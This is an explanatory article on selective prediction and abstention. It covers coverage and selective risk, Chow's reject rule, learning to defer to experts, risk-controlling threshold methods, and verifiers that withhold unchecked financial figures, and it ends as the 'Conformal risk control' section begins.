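# Selective prediction and abstention, from classifiers to systems that withhold unverified numbers

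## What does it mean for a system to withhold an answer?

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, returns a category for every input, even when it is close to guessing. A selective classifier may also return nothing and leave the case to a person or a slower procedure. This avoids the mistakes it would have made on those cases but also loses the right answers it would have given. Most of the subject concerns how many answers a system has to give up for a given reduction in error, and how it can give up as few as possible. Researchers worked this out first for classifiers. The same question now arises for assistants built on language models, where a designer may want to withhold a number until a separate check has confirmed it.

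The idea of withholding an answer comes from machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to reading smudged characters. His design had one channel for each character and a further "rejection channel", and one of his criteria was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. Both papers' results depend on the designer knowing the probabilities involved. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied what a program can achieve when it has to learn from a finite sample, and adopted the name "selective classification". Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification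 for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to deep networks. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, surveyed the work on language models. Systems that check individual numbers are newer. Solatorio (2025), at the World Bank, proposed a protocol in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* for checking figures when they are displayed, and in 2026 several groups published verifiers for financial figures.

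### Coverage and selective risk

The definitions in use today are close to those of El-Yaniv and Wiener. A selective predictor is a pair $(f, g)$. The predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and produces an answer $f(x)$. The selection function $g$ decides whether that answer goes out: $g(x) = 1$ means release it, $g(x) = 0$ means abstain. (El-Yaniv and Wiener also allow values in between, in which case $g(x)$ is the probability of answering.)

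Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of all cases in which the system releases an answer:

$$\phi(g) = E[g(X)]$$

Here $E$ stands for the average over the cases that the system will meet. Selective risk is the average loss among released answers only:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)]}{\phi(g)}$$

Here $Y$ is the true answer, and the loss $\ell$ measures how bad a mistake is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the answers the system releases. For a predictor of quantities, such as the strength of a concrete mix, the loss might be the squared error. The factor $g(X)$ in the numerator removes the loss on every case where the system abstained, and dividing by coverage gives the average loss over the released cases.

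Neither selective risk nor coverage means much alone. A system that answers only one question in a thousand, and gets it right, has a selective risk of zero but is of little use. Researchers therefore usually report a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the rule for releasing answers is loosened.

Drawing the curve normally means varying a threshold on a confidence score, which ranks answers from most to least likely to be right. The system releases an answer when its score reaches the threshold. In a neural network, the score is often the largest of the final output values, one for each category. There are good reasons to doubt that these values are probabilities, as people tend to read them, but Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that selection needs only a sensible ranking. For example, if all the scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring them preserves their order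 and so leaves the curve unchanged.

A selection function does not have to be a threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse one rule that answers only when every hypothesis that fits the training data gives the same label. This rule never errs if one of the hypotheses under consideration is exactly right, but it may abstain often.

### Ten predictions

Suppose a classifier has made ten predictions, with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.51. The fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold removes predictions one at a time, starting with the lowest score.

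| Lowest score released | Answers released | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.58 | 9 | 3 | 90% | 33.3% |
| 0.65 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.72 | 7 | 2 | 70% | 28.6% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.88 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |

At first, abstention lowers the error rate. Dropping the two least confident predictions removes two mistakes and reduces the error rate from 40% to 25%. At 60% coverage, it is 16.7%. But raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 makes the remaining answers less reliable, because it removes two of the six predictions, both correct, and keeps the mistake at 0.90. The error rate rises back to 25%, and falls to zero only when the threshold passes 0.90.

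In general, dropping an answer lowers selective risk only if its loss is greater than the current average. Dropping a right answer raises the error rate unless the rate is already zero. The curve therefore falls steadily as coverage shrinks only if the score ranks the wrong answers below the right ones, and Geifman and El-Yaniv say that one cannot expect a score that good. A perfect ranking of these ten predictions would reach zero error at 60% coverage, because six are right, but the actual ranking reaches it only at 30%.

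Some of the jaggedness comes from having only ten cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, measured the same kind of curve on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. With a plain threshold on the network's largest output, error fell smoothly and steeply, from 6.79% at full coverage to 2.89% at 90%, 1.05% at 80% and 0.42% at 70%. However, more data would not smooth a curve whose bumps come from a cluster of confident mistakes, because a rising threshold removes those mistakes last.

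The figures for the ten predictions also come from a sample, whereas the formulas refer to every case the system will ever receive, and the two can differ widely. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a threshold to give 75% coverage on the training photographs, the network answered only about 64% of the test photographs.

### A number that must pass a check

The second case is an assistant that reports figures about companies. An analyst asks how much a company's revenue grew in fiscal year 2025. The assistant proposes 8.0%, based on revenue of \$4.32 billion, up from \$4.00 billion the year before. Before the analyst sees this figure, it goes to a verifier, a procedure separate from the answer's generator that checks the answer against evidence or rules. The verifier might look up both revenues in the company's published accounts, confirm that they belong to the right years, and redo the division.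 It returns one of three verdicts: "accept", "reject", or "cannot tell". A gate then turns the verdict into an action. The simplest cautious gate releases the figure on "accept" and withholds it otherwise.

The verifier and the gate together do the job of $g$. "Withhold" is a better word than "abstain" here, because the assistant has produced an answer and a later step holds it back. Classifiers can work in a similar way. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a filter that uses only the input, before any prediction is made, from a "dependent" rejector that also uses the prediction. A verifier for numbers resembles a dependent rejector because it reads the answer, but much of the information it uses (the accounts, the definition of the growth rate) comes from outside the model.

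Withholding is also stricter than labelling. Solatorio's protocol marks a number only if it matches a record in an authoritative source. He calls the protocol fail-closed because every other number counts as unverified, including any whose check fails or is never completed. But an unverified number may still appear in the text without the mark, and a reader who overlooks the missing mark may take the number as verified. A gate that withholds the number prevents this mistake.

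The vocabulary in this newer work has not settled, and the word "coverage" causes confusion. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for financial answers and tests it on 357 answers from agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps with tools. It reports a "coverage" of 81.2%, but this is a decision rate, meaning that the verifier either accepted or rejected 290 of the answers and abstained on the rest. It rejected 200 of the 290 and accepted 90, so a gate that released only accepted answers would have shown the user about 25% of the total. Of the 90 accepted answers, 21 were wrong, which makes the selective risk 23.3%. Anyone who read the 81.2% as coverage in the classifier's sense would think the system releases more than three times as many answers as it does.

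### Reasons for withholding

A system can withhold an answer for quite different reasons. The familiar one in classifiers is low confidence, where the answer's score is below the threshold but nobody has found anything wrong with the answer itself. Hendrickx and colleagues trace low confidence to two sources. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, perhaps because the categories overlap or because the model is too simple. The other is novelty, where the input is too unlike the training data. Both are judgements about a kind of case, and the particular answer may well be right.

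A failed check is evidence against the particular answer being checked. If the accounts give revenue for fiscal 2025 as \$4.12 billion, growth was 3.0% and the proposed 8.0% is wrong, however confident the model was. In one case Guan and colleagues examined, an agent reported that a retailer's income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. The agent had consulted the wrong table. Checking the figure against the right table reveals such a mistake, even when the answer is fluent and its arithmetic is tidy.

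Sometimes, though, the verifier cannot finish its check. The accounts for 2025 may be missing, or the verifier may be unable to work out which line in them the question refers to. The 8.0% could still be correct. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) examines the cases in which its own financial verifier reached no decision. The verifier had failed to establish a formula, resolve the evidence, or obtain a usable number from the answer. In several of the cases with unresolved evidence, the source contained the necessary values but the verifier had not connected them with the concepts in the question, so the withheld answer reflected the verifier's limits more than the accuracy of the figure.

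Guan and colleagues' system treats rejection and abstention as different verdicts. It rejects an answer only when a fixed rule has proved a violation. It abstains when evidence is insufficient, because a lack of evidence does not show that a value is wrong. If a learned model flags an answer, the verdict is still only "cannot tell".

The line is harder to draw when a check breaks down partway. In *Bounded Loops*, a study of checks on software agents' work, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) give the example of a file that the checker cannot parse. The agent may have written a bad file, or the checker's own file may be damaged, and the two cases can look identical byte for byte. They go by who was responsible for the file, which the designer must declare before the run begins. A check can also reject an answer by mistake. In one case that Hall and colleagues describe, the verifier rejected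 a correct answer for fiscal 2025 because it compared the answer with facts for fiscal 2026.

Distinguishing these causes matters because they need different fixes. If the model has low confidence, the fix may be a better model or a human reader. If a check fails, someone has to correct the figure or the check. If a check is unfinished, the system needs the missing document or a better way to find the right line in a document, and asking the model to try again may not help.

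### Refusals on policy grounds

Many writers also use "abstention" for a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a poison. Wen and colleagues, for example, say a system should abstain if the question is unanswerable, if the model is not confident enough, or if answering would conflict with human values, including safety and privacy. That definition is reasonable for a survey of everything that makes a chatbot decline, but it does not fit the measurements above. A model may be able to answer a dangerous question correctly and still decline because of what someone could do with the answer.

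Counting policy refusals as abstentions would make coverage hard to interpret. Suppose a system receives 100 requests, refuses 20 on policy grounds and answers the other 80 regardless of its confidence. Its coverage would be 80%, the same as that of a system that withheld its 20 least confident answers to avoid errors. The simplest remedy is to exclude refused requests from the total before computing coverage.

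With unanswerable questions, by contrast, the problem is whether any answer could be right. If the company in the second case had not yet published its 2025 accounts, a well-made assistant would have low confidence in any growth figure. But Wen and colleagues caution that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a question can be answered. An assistant might still propose 8.0%, and the verifier would have to return "cannot tell" because there would be no accounts to compare it with.

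## When is it best for a classifier to abstain?

Whether a classifier should abstain depends on what happens to the cases it doesn't classify. If a clerk can read a smudged character in a few seconds, the machine can abstain often, but if nobody can read it, a guess may be better than nothing. The oldest way to express this is to assign a penalty to abstaining. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions in 1957, and his 1970 paper gave what is now called Chow's rule.

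### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs $c$, the reject cost. Suppose also that the designer knows the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of every category $y$ for each input $x$. A classifier that answers $\hat{y}$ is wrong with probability $1 - p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, which is therefore its expected loss. The best answer is the most probable category, with an expected loss of

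$$r(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

This is the conditional risk, the average loss over all cases with the same input $x$. Abstaining incurs a loss of $c$ on every input, so the classifier should answer when $r(x)$ is below $c$ and abstain when it is above. If the two are equal, either choice is equally good. The choice on one input does not affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss on each input also minimizes the overall average loss.

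For example, suppose an input has three possible categories with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reject cost is 0.25. Answering with the most probable category has an expected loss of 0.30, the probability that the answer is wrong. Abstaining has a loss of 0.25, so the classifier should abstain. If the reject cost were 0.35, it should answer.

With $K$ categories, abstaining cannot reduce expected loss if the reject cost is above $1 - 1/K$. The most probable category has a probability of at least $1/K$, so the conditional risk of predicting it is at most $1 - 1/K$. This limit is 2/3 for three categories and 1/2 for two. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, explain the two-category limit by noting that a random guess has an expected loss of only 1/2. If the reject cost is zero, a classifier can avoid all loss by always abstaining.

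Chow treated all mistakes as equally bad, but the same reasoning works for any loss, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) explain in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and compares that loss with the reject cost. This answer need not be the most probable category. In the example, suppose that mistaking the second category for the first has a loss of 5 instead of 1. Answering with the first category then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. The second category is the better answer even though its probability is only 0.2, because its expected loss is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

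Chow's rule does not require exact probabilities. With two categories and a reject cost of 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" if that category's probability is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 does not affect the decision. But an estimate on the wrong side of a threshold does change the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. Separate thresholds make sense if, say, a model is overconfident about only one category.

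Chow also worked out how fast errors fall as a classifier rejects more cases, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. Suppose the designer lowers the threshold on conditional risk slightly from $t$. The newly rejected cases are those with a conditional risk of about $t$, so a share $t$ of them would have been mistakes. If $E$ is the share of all inputs that the classifier answers wrongly and $R$ is the share it rejects, then

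$$dE = -t \, dR$$

At a threshold of 0.40, rejecting another 100 cases removes about 40 mistakes. At 0.05, rejecting another 100 removes only about 5 mistakes and loses about 95 correct answers. Abstention therefore has diminishing returns as the threshold falls, even when the designer knows every probability exactly.

### Targets instead of costs

Chow's rule requires someone to choose the reject cost. Franc and colleagues point out that this is hard when mistakes and rejections have costs in different units. A hospital, for example, would have to weigh a missed tumour against ten minutes of a radiologist's time. It may find it easier to say what error rate it will accept, or how many scans its staff can read. Either target can be used to formulate the problem without a reject cost. Franc and colleagues credit both formulations to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, who treated the two-category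 case.

| Formulation | What the designer sets | What the system optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Reject cost | The price of abstaining | Lowest expected loss, including the price of abstentions |
| Risk cap ("bounded improvement") | The highest acceptable selective risk | Most coverage |
| Coverage floor ("bounded abstention") | The lowest acceptable coverage | Lowest selective risk |

Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy. The classifier gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, and the selection function compares its conditional risk with a threshold $\gamma$:

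$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x) < \gamma \\ \tau & \text{if } r(x) = \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } r(x) > \gamma \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the probability of releasing an answer whose risk equals the threshold. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, had already proved the result for the reject cost and the risk cap.

A threshold on conditional risk is best because it releases the answers with the lowest risk. Suppose a system instead releases some answers with a conditional risk of 0.2 and withholds an equal number with a risk of 0.1. Swapping the two groups would lower the selective risk without changing coverage. Such a swap is possible whenever a system withholds answers with a lower risk than those it releases.

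This argument also works for a mediocre classifier. Franc and colleagues show that, for any fixed classifier, the best selection function is still a threshold on that classifier's own conditional risk. A designer can therefore add the best possible abstention rule to a model someone else trained, as long as the designer can rank its answers by risk.

The three formulations set the threshold differently. With a reject cost, the threshold equals the cost. With a risk cap or a coverage floor, it depends on the mix of inputs, and the designer may have to estimate it from data. Ties also matter more, because releasing every tied answer may exceed the risk cap, while releasing none may reduce coverage more than necessary.

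### A cap on the average

Suppose that half of the inputs are easy, with a conditional risk of 0.02, and half are hard, with a conditional risk of 0.10. The designer caps selective risk at 0.05. Releasing only the easy answers gives a selective risk of 0.02, well below the cap, but a coverage of only 50%. Releasing everything gives 0.06, which is too high. The best strategy is to release all the easy answers and a random share $q$ of the hard ones, with $q$ as large as the cap allows:

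$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5q \times 0.10}{0.5 + 0.5q} = 0.05$$

The solution is $q = 0.6$. Each easy answer's chance of error is 0.03 below the cap and each hard one's is 0.05 above it, so the easy half offsets three fifths of the hard half. Out of 1,000 inputs, the system releases 500 easy answers, about 10 of them wrong, and 300 hard answers, about 30 of them wrong. That is about 40 mistakes in 800 answers, an error rate of 5% at 80% coverage.

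Each of the 300 hard answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, twice the cap, because the cap applies to the average across all released answers. Someone who asks only hard questions will therefore find that 10% of the released answers are wrong, even though the system meets its 5% target overall. To keep every released answer's chance of being wrong at or below 5%, the designer has to set the threshold to 0.05. The system then releases only the easy answers, and coverage falls to 50%. A reject cost of 0.05 has the same effect.

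The example also shows that the three formulations are not quite interchangeable. A coverage floor of 80% leads to the same strategy as the cap, but no reject cost makes that strategy the only optimal one. If the reject cost is between 0.02 and 0.10, the system should release only the easy answers. If it is above 0.10, the system should release everything. At exactly 0.10, releasing a hard answer has the same expected loss as withholding it, so releasing 60% of the hard answers is no better than releasing any other share.

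Large ties in risk are unusual. When conditional risk varies continuously from case to case, exact ties have probability zero and the best strategy involves no randomness. When large ties do occur, choosing at random among the tied cases may seem arbitrary, especially to a person whose case the system turns away.

### Abstaining until the data settle the matter

So far, the designer has known all the probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener instead consider a learner that has only a finite set of labelled examples. Their main assumption is that the labels contain no noise. The learner starts with a fixed set of hypotheses, one of which labels every input correctly, but the learner does not know which.

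Suppose a metal part fails a stress test if it is thinner than some unknown cut-off and passes otherwise. In the training data, the thickest part that failed measured 2.1 mm and the thinnest part that passed measured 2.6 mm. Any cut-off between these two values fits the data. Under all of them, a 1.8 mm part fails and a 3.0 mm part passes, so the classifier can label both with certainty. A 2.4 mm part passes under some and fails under others, so the classifier abstains.

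This rule never errs because the true hypothesis is among those that fit the data, so any label they all give is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other rule that guarantees zero errors can have higher coverage. If a classifier did label the 2.4 mm part, the label could be wrong, because a cut-off that fits the data would give the part the other label.

The cost of this certainty is lower coverage. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the best possible coverage as one minus the probability of the region where the fitting hypotheses disagree. More examples shrink the region. For a finite set of $|F|$ hypotheses and $m$ training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, coverage is at least

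$$1 - \frac{|F| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

With 100 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, this guarantees no coverage from 70 examples, about 93% from 1,000, and about 99% from 10,000.

An ordinary learner that always answers, using any hypothesis that fits the data, does well under the same assumptions. The standard bound on its error rate has $\ln |F|$ where the coverage bound has $|F| \ln 2$, so with 1,000 examples its error rate is at most about 0.8%. Guaranteeing no errors may therefore mean giving up as many as 7% of the answers to avoid errors on fewer than 1%. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that in the worst case coverage really does fall in proportion to the number of hypotheses, so this loss is not just a weakness of their proof.

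With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can be zero no matter how many examples the classifier has seen. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true boundary is a straight line between them. The lines that fit the training data all agree about the points inside a polygon whose corners lie on an arc. But the polygon meets the arc only at its corners, so a new input almost never falls inside it. This result depends on the unusual arrangement of the inputs, and the same rule has a useful guarantee of coverage when inputs are drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

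The rule is also practical for straight-line boundaries, because the classifier can apply it without listing every line that fits the training data. It adds the new input to the training data, first as a positive example and then as a negative one, and tests each time whether a line can still separate the two categories. If a line can do so both times, the classifier abstains.

These abstentions have a different cause from those under Chow's rule. The 2.4 mm part has a definite answer, which more training data would eventually reveal. The input with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 remains uncertain however much data the designer collects, because cases that look the same belong to different categories.

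Most real problems have noisy labels or no hypothesis that is exactly right, so nobody can guarantee zero errors. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) aim instead to match the best available hypothesis on the cases where the classifier answers. They show that this is possible in theory if the classifier can choose where to abstain, and that under certain conditions the region where it abstains shrinks as the data grow. However, the best hypothesis may make many mistakes, and matching it does not remove them. Their strategy is also hard to compute, so they use an approximation in practice.

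### Learning the rejector and the classifier together

A designer who cannot work out conditional risks often uses the classifier's own score in their place. Cortes and colleagues show how this can fail. They propose learning two functions together: a predictor $h$, and a rejector $r$ that abstains when $r(x) \le 0$. (This $r$ is not the conditional risk.) The pair's loss on an example is

$$L(h, r, x, y) = \mathbb{1}[h(x) \text{ is wrong}]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) > 0] + c\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) \le 0]$$

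where each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The pair pays 1 for a wrong answer that it releases and $c$ for an abstention.

A numerical version of their example shows why the rejector may need to be separate. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Those above 6 are all positive, those between 3 and 6 are all negative, and those below 3 are an even mixture. The predictor can only choose a single cut-off and answer "positive" above it. The best cut-off is 6, and the natural confidence score is the distance from it. This score is lowest near 6, where the predictor is always right, and fairly high below 3, where it is right only half the time. With a reject cost of 0.2, the best use of this score is never to abstain, which gives an average loss of 0.15. A separate rejector that abstains below 3 reduces the loss to 0.06.

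This is consistent with the theorem of Franc and colleagues. In the example, the true conditional risk is 0.5 for inputs below 3 and zero for all others, so a threshold on that risk would reject exactly the right inputs. The distance from the cut-off fails only because it ranks the inputs differently from the risk.

Learning the predictor and rejector together from data is difficult because the loss jumps between 0, $c$ and 1. A small change in either function usually leaves the loss the same, so it doesn't show a training algorithm how to improve them. Cortes and colleagues therefore minimise a surrogate, a convex function that is never smaller than the true loss and that an algorithm can reduce step by step. They prove that, with suitable constants and no limit on the functions available, the pair that minimises this surrogate makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. They also report a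 notable improvement over the best existing confidence-based method in their experiments. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, the general advantage of joint learning is that it can exploit dependencies between the predictor and rejector.

When an existing predictor cannot be retrained, it cannot be learned jointly with a rejector. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) therefore trains only the rejector. The guarantees for joint training do not apply because the fixed predictor is not the best possible, so the paper proves separate guarantees for its own surrogate loss. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) analyses both approaches for problems with more than two categories.

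### Deferring to a second decision maker

A fixed reject cost is a simplification. When a classifier abstains, the case usually goes to a person or another model, which may also be wrong. The reject cost is then that person's or model's chance of error, which varies from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a reject cost $c(x)$ that depends on the input.

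Researchers call the resulting problem "learning to defer". *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who included human experts' decisions in the loss. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the best rule is to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's most probable category. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) describes this as a generalisation of Chow's rule. Chow's version is the special case in which the expert has the same chance of error, $c$, on every input.

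Suppose a classifier reads scans of three kinds, and a doctor reads the scans on which it abstains.

| Kind of scan | Classifier's chance of error | Doctor's chance of error | Fixed reject cost of 0.25 | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.30 | 0.40 | Doctor reads it | Classifier answers |
| Unusual | 0.30 | 0.10 | Doctor reads it | Doctor reads it |
| Routine | 0.10 | 0.02 | Classifier answers | Doctor reads it |

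With 100 scans of each kind, the fixed reject cost leads to about 60 mistakes (40, 10 and 10), and the deferral rule to about 42 (30, 10 and 2). Under the deferral rule, the classifier keeps the blurred scans because the doctor is wrong about them even more often than it is, and it passes the routine scans to the doctor even though it is usually right about them.

This rule doesn't count the doctor's time. Suppose each consultation adds a loss one tenth as large as that of a mistake. Deferring a routine scan then has an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, which is more than the classifier's 0.10, so the classifier should answer. It should still defer the unusual scans, where the expected loss is 0.20 if it defers and 0.30 if it answers.

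To apply the rule, the system has to estimate how often the doctor is right on cases like the present one, not just overall, so its training data must include the doctor's answers as well as the true ones. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains the classifier and the deferral decision together, so that the model can adapt to the expert it works with. It reduces the task to cost-sensitive learning, in which different choices carry different penalties. "Defer" becomes one more choice alongside the categories, and it is penalized on the examples that the expert gets wrong.

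Their surrogate loss leads to the best deferral rule when there is no limit on the functions available, but this guarantee can fail for real models, which can only represent a limited set of functions. According to *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), researchers showed in 2023 that this surrogate and a later alternative may miss a perfect solution even when the limited set contains one. The paper looks for surrogates that succeed in both situations.

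The rule extends to several experts. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) reduces the problem to comparing the classifier with the expert who has the lowest expected loss on the input. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves the rule for the case where all mistakes are equally bad: the classifier answers if its most probable category is at least as likely to be right as the best expert, and otherwise that expert decides. The best expert may differ between inputs. A second doctor who is worse than the first on average can still reduce the number of mistakes if, on some scans, they are more likely to be right than both the first doctor and the classifier.

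## How can the error rate among released answers be guaranteed?

A designer who has capped selective risk at 5% needs a threshold that meets the cap on future cases. If the designer tries several thresholds on a labelled sample and keeps the one that releases the most answers with an error rate of 5% or less, the chosen threshold tends to have a higher error rate on future cases than on the sample.

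Suppose a threshold's true selective risk is 6%, and it releases 300 answers from the sample. By chance, 15 or fewer of them will be wrong about 28% of the time, so the threshold will appear to meet the cap. With ten such thresholds, each tested on its own sample of 300, at least one would appear to meet the cap about 96% of the time. Thresholds tried on a single sample share many answers, so this probability is lower for them, but choosing the one that does best still favors thresholds that had fewer errors by chance.

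The ten predictions from the first example show the same problem on a small scale. A threshold of 0.95 released three answers, all right. If each had a 30% chance of being wrong, all three would still be right about a third of the time. One mistake, at 0.90, happened to fall just below the threshold in this sample, and future mistakes may well score above 0.95.

### The binomial bound

If the designer fixes a threshold in advance, and the labelled cases are independent draws from the same source as the future ones, then the number of mistakes among $n$ released answers follows a binomial distribution. Suppose the sample contains $e$ mistakes. The binomial bound $b$ is the error rate at which $e$ or fewer mistakes would have a probability of exactly $\delta$:

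$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

If the true selective risk were above $b$, a sample this good would occur with probability less than $\delta$. The designer can therefore claim that the risk is at most $b$, and the claim will be false for at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that this is the tightest possible numerical bound in this setting, and that simpler formulas, such as Hoeffding's inequality, only approximate it.

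If there are no mistakes, the sum has one term, $(1-b)^n = \delta$, and so

$$b = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

With 300 answers, no mistakes and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 1%. With three answers, it is 63%, so the perfect record at the 0.95 threshold is almost no evidence of a low error rate. For this value of $\delta$ the bound is roughly $3/n$, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 0.1% requires about 3,000 released answers without a mistake. Three mistakes among 300 answers, an observed rate of 1%, raise the bound to about 2.6%.

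### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv built this bound into an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target for selective risk, a value of $\delta$ and $m$ labelled cases, and looks for the threshold that releases the most answers within the target:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold to the score of the middle case, which releases about half of the answers.
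3. Count the mistakes among the released answers and compute the binomial bound, using $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$, where $k$ is $\log_2 m$ rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold. Otherwise, raise it. In either case, move to the middle of the range that remains.
5. After $k$ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ corrects for trying $k$ thresholds. If each of the $k$ bounds fails with a probability of at most $\delta/k$, the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. The binary search keeps this correction small because it tries few thresholds, only 13 for 5,000 labelled cases. With $\delta = 0.05$ and no mistakes in 300 released answers, the bound on the error rate is 1.8%, compared with 1.0% without the correction and 3.8% when correcting for all 5,000 possible thresholds.

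The correction assumes that each threshold was chosen without seeing the labels, but from the second round on, the search chooses each threshold based on earlier results. Geifman and El-Yaniv give only a proof sketch, which does not address this dependence. A cautious designer could correct for every threshold the search might have reached and accept the looser bound. The algorithm also guarantees only the bound it returns, which can be far above the target if the confidence score ranks answers badly.

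In their 2017 experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\delta$ to 0.001. They used half of each validation set to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. The CIFAR-10 network was 93.54% accurate when it answered everything.

| Task | Target | Error rate on the test half | Coverage on the test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
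| ImageNet (1,000 categories), top five guesses | 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet, top guess only | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |

In the third row, an answer counts as right if the true category is among the network's five most probable. Both ImageNet rows use the ResNet-50 network. Despite the gap in the proof, the test error stayed below the returned bound in all 38 settings that Geifman and El-Yaniv reported. These networks are now dated, but the table still shows how much the underlying model affects the share of cases that can be answered under a guarantee. With a 2% error target, the CIFAR-100 network answered about a fifth of its cases.

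### Learn then Test

A designer can avoid the problem with the binary search by fixing the thresholds, and the order in which to test them, before looking at the labelled sample. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does this by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis for each threshold is that its risk exceeds the cap $\alpha$. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of mistakes if the risk were exactly $\alpha$. For selective classification, this is the binomial sum above with $\alpha$ in place of $b$.

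One option is to test all $N$ thresholds and certify those with a p-value below $\delta/N$. Another, fixed sequence testing, usually certifies more. The designer starts with the threshold that seems most likely to be safe, works towards the riskier ones, and stops at the first p-value above $\delta$. Suppose the cap is 5% and $\delta$ is 0.05:

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong among them | p-value | Result |
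|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 0.037 | Certified |
| 0.90 | 300 | 8 | 0.034 | Certified |
| 0.85 | 400 | 14 | 0.099 | Stop |
| 0.80 | 500 | 15 | 0.020 | Not tested |

The designer uses 0.90, the lowest certified threshold. The threshold of 0.80 would have passed, but the procedure never reaches it. In return, the designer can use the full $\delta$ for every test. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the probability of that is at most $\delta$.

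At these settings, a threshold that releases fewer than 59 answers cannot pass, even if all of them are correct. A sequence that starts with such a threshold would stop at once and certify nothing, so the starting point needs some care. In their test of selective classification on ImageNet, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out every threshold that released fewer than 25 answers.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the labelled sample, the chosen threshold's risk on future cases is at most $\alpha$. It doesn't require the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises, and it works for other losses as long as the designer can compute a valid p-value. The same paper applies it to predictions of household medical spending, where the system abstains if a second model predicts a large error.

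### Conformal risk control

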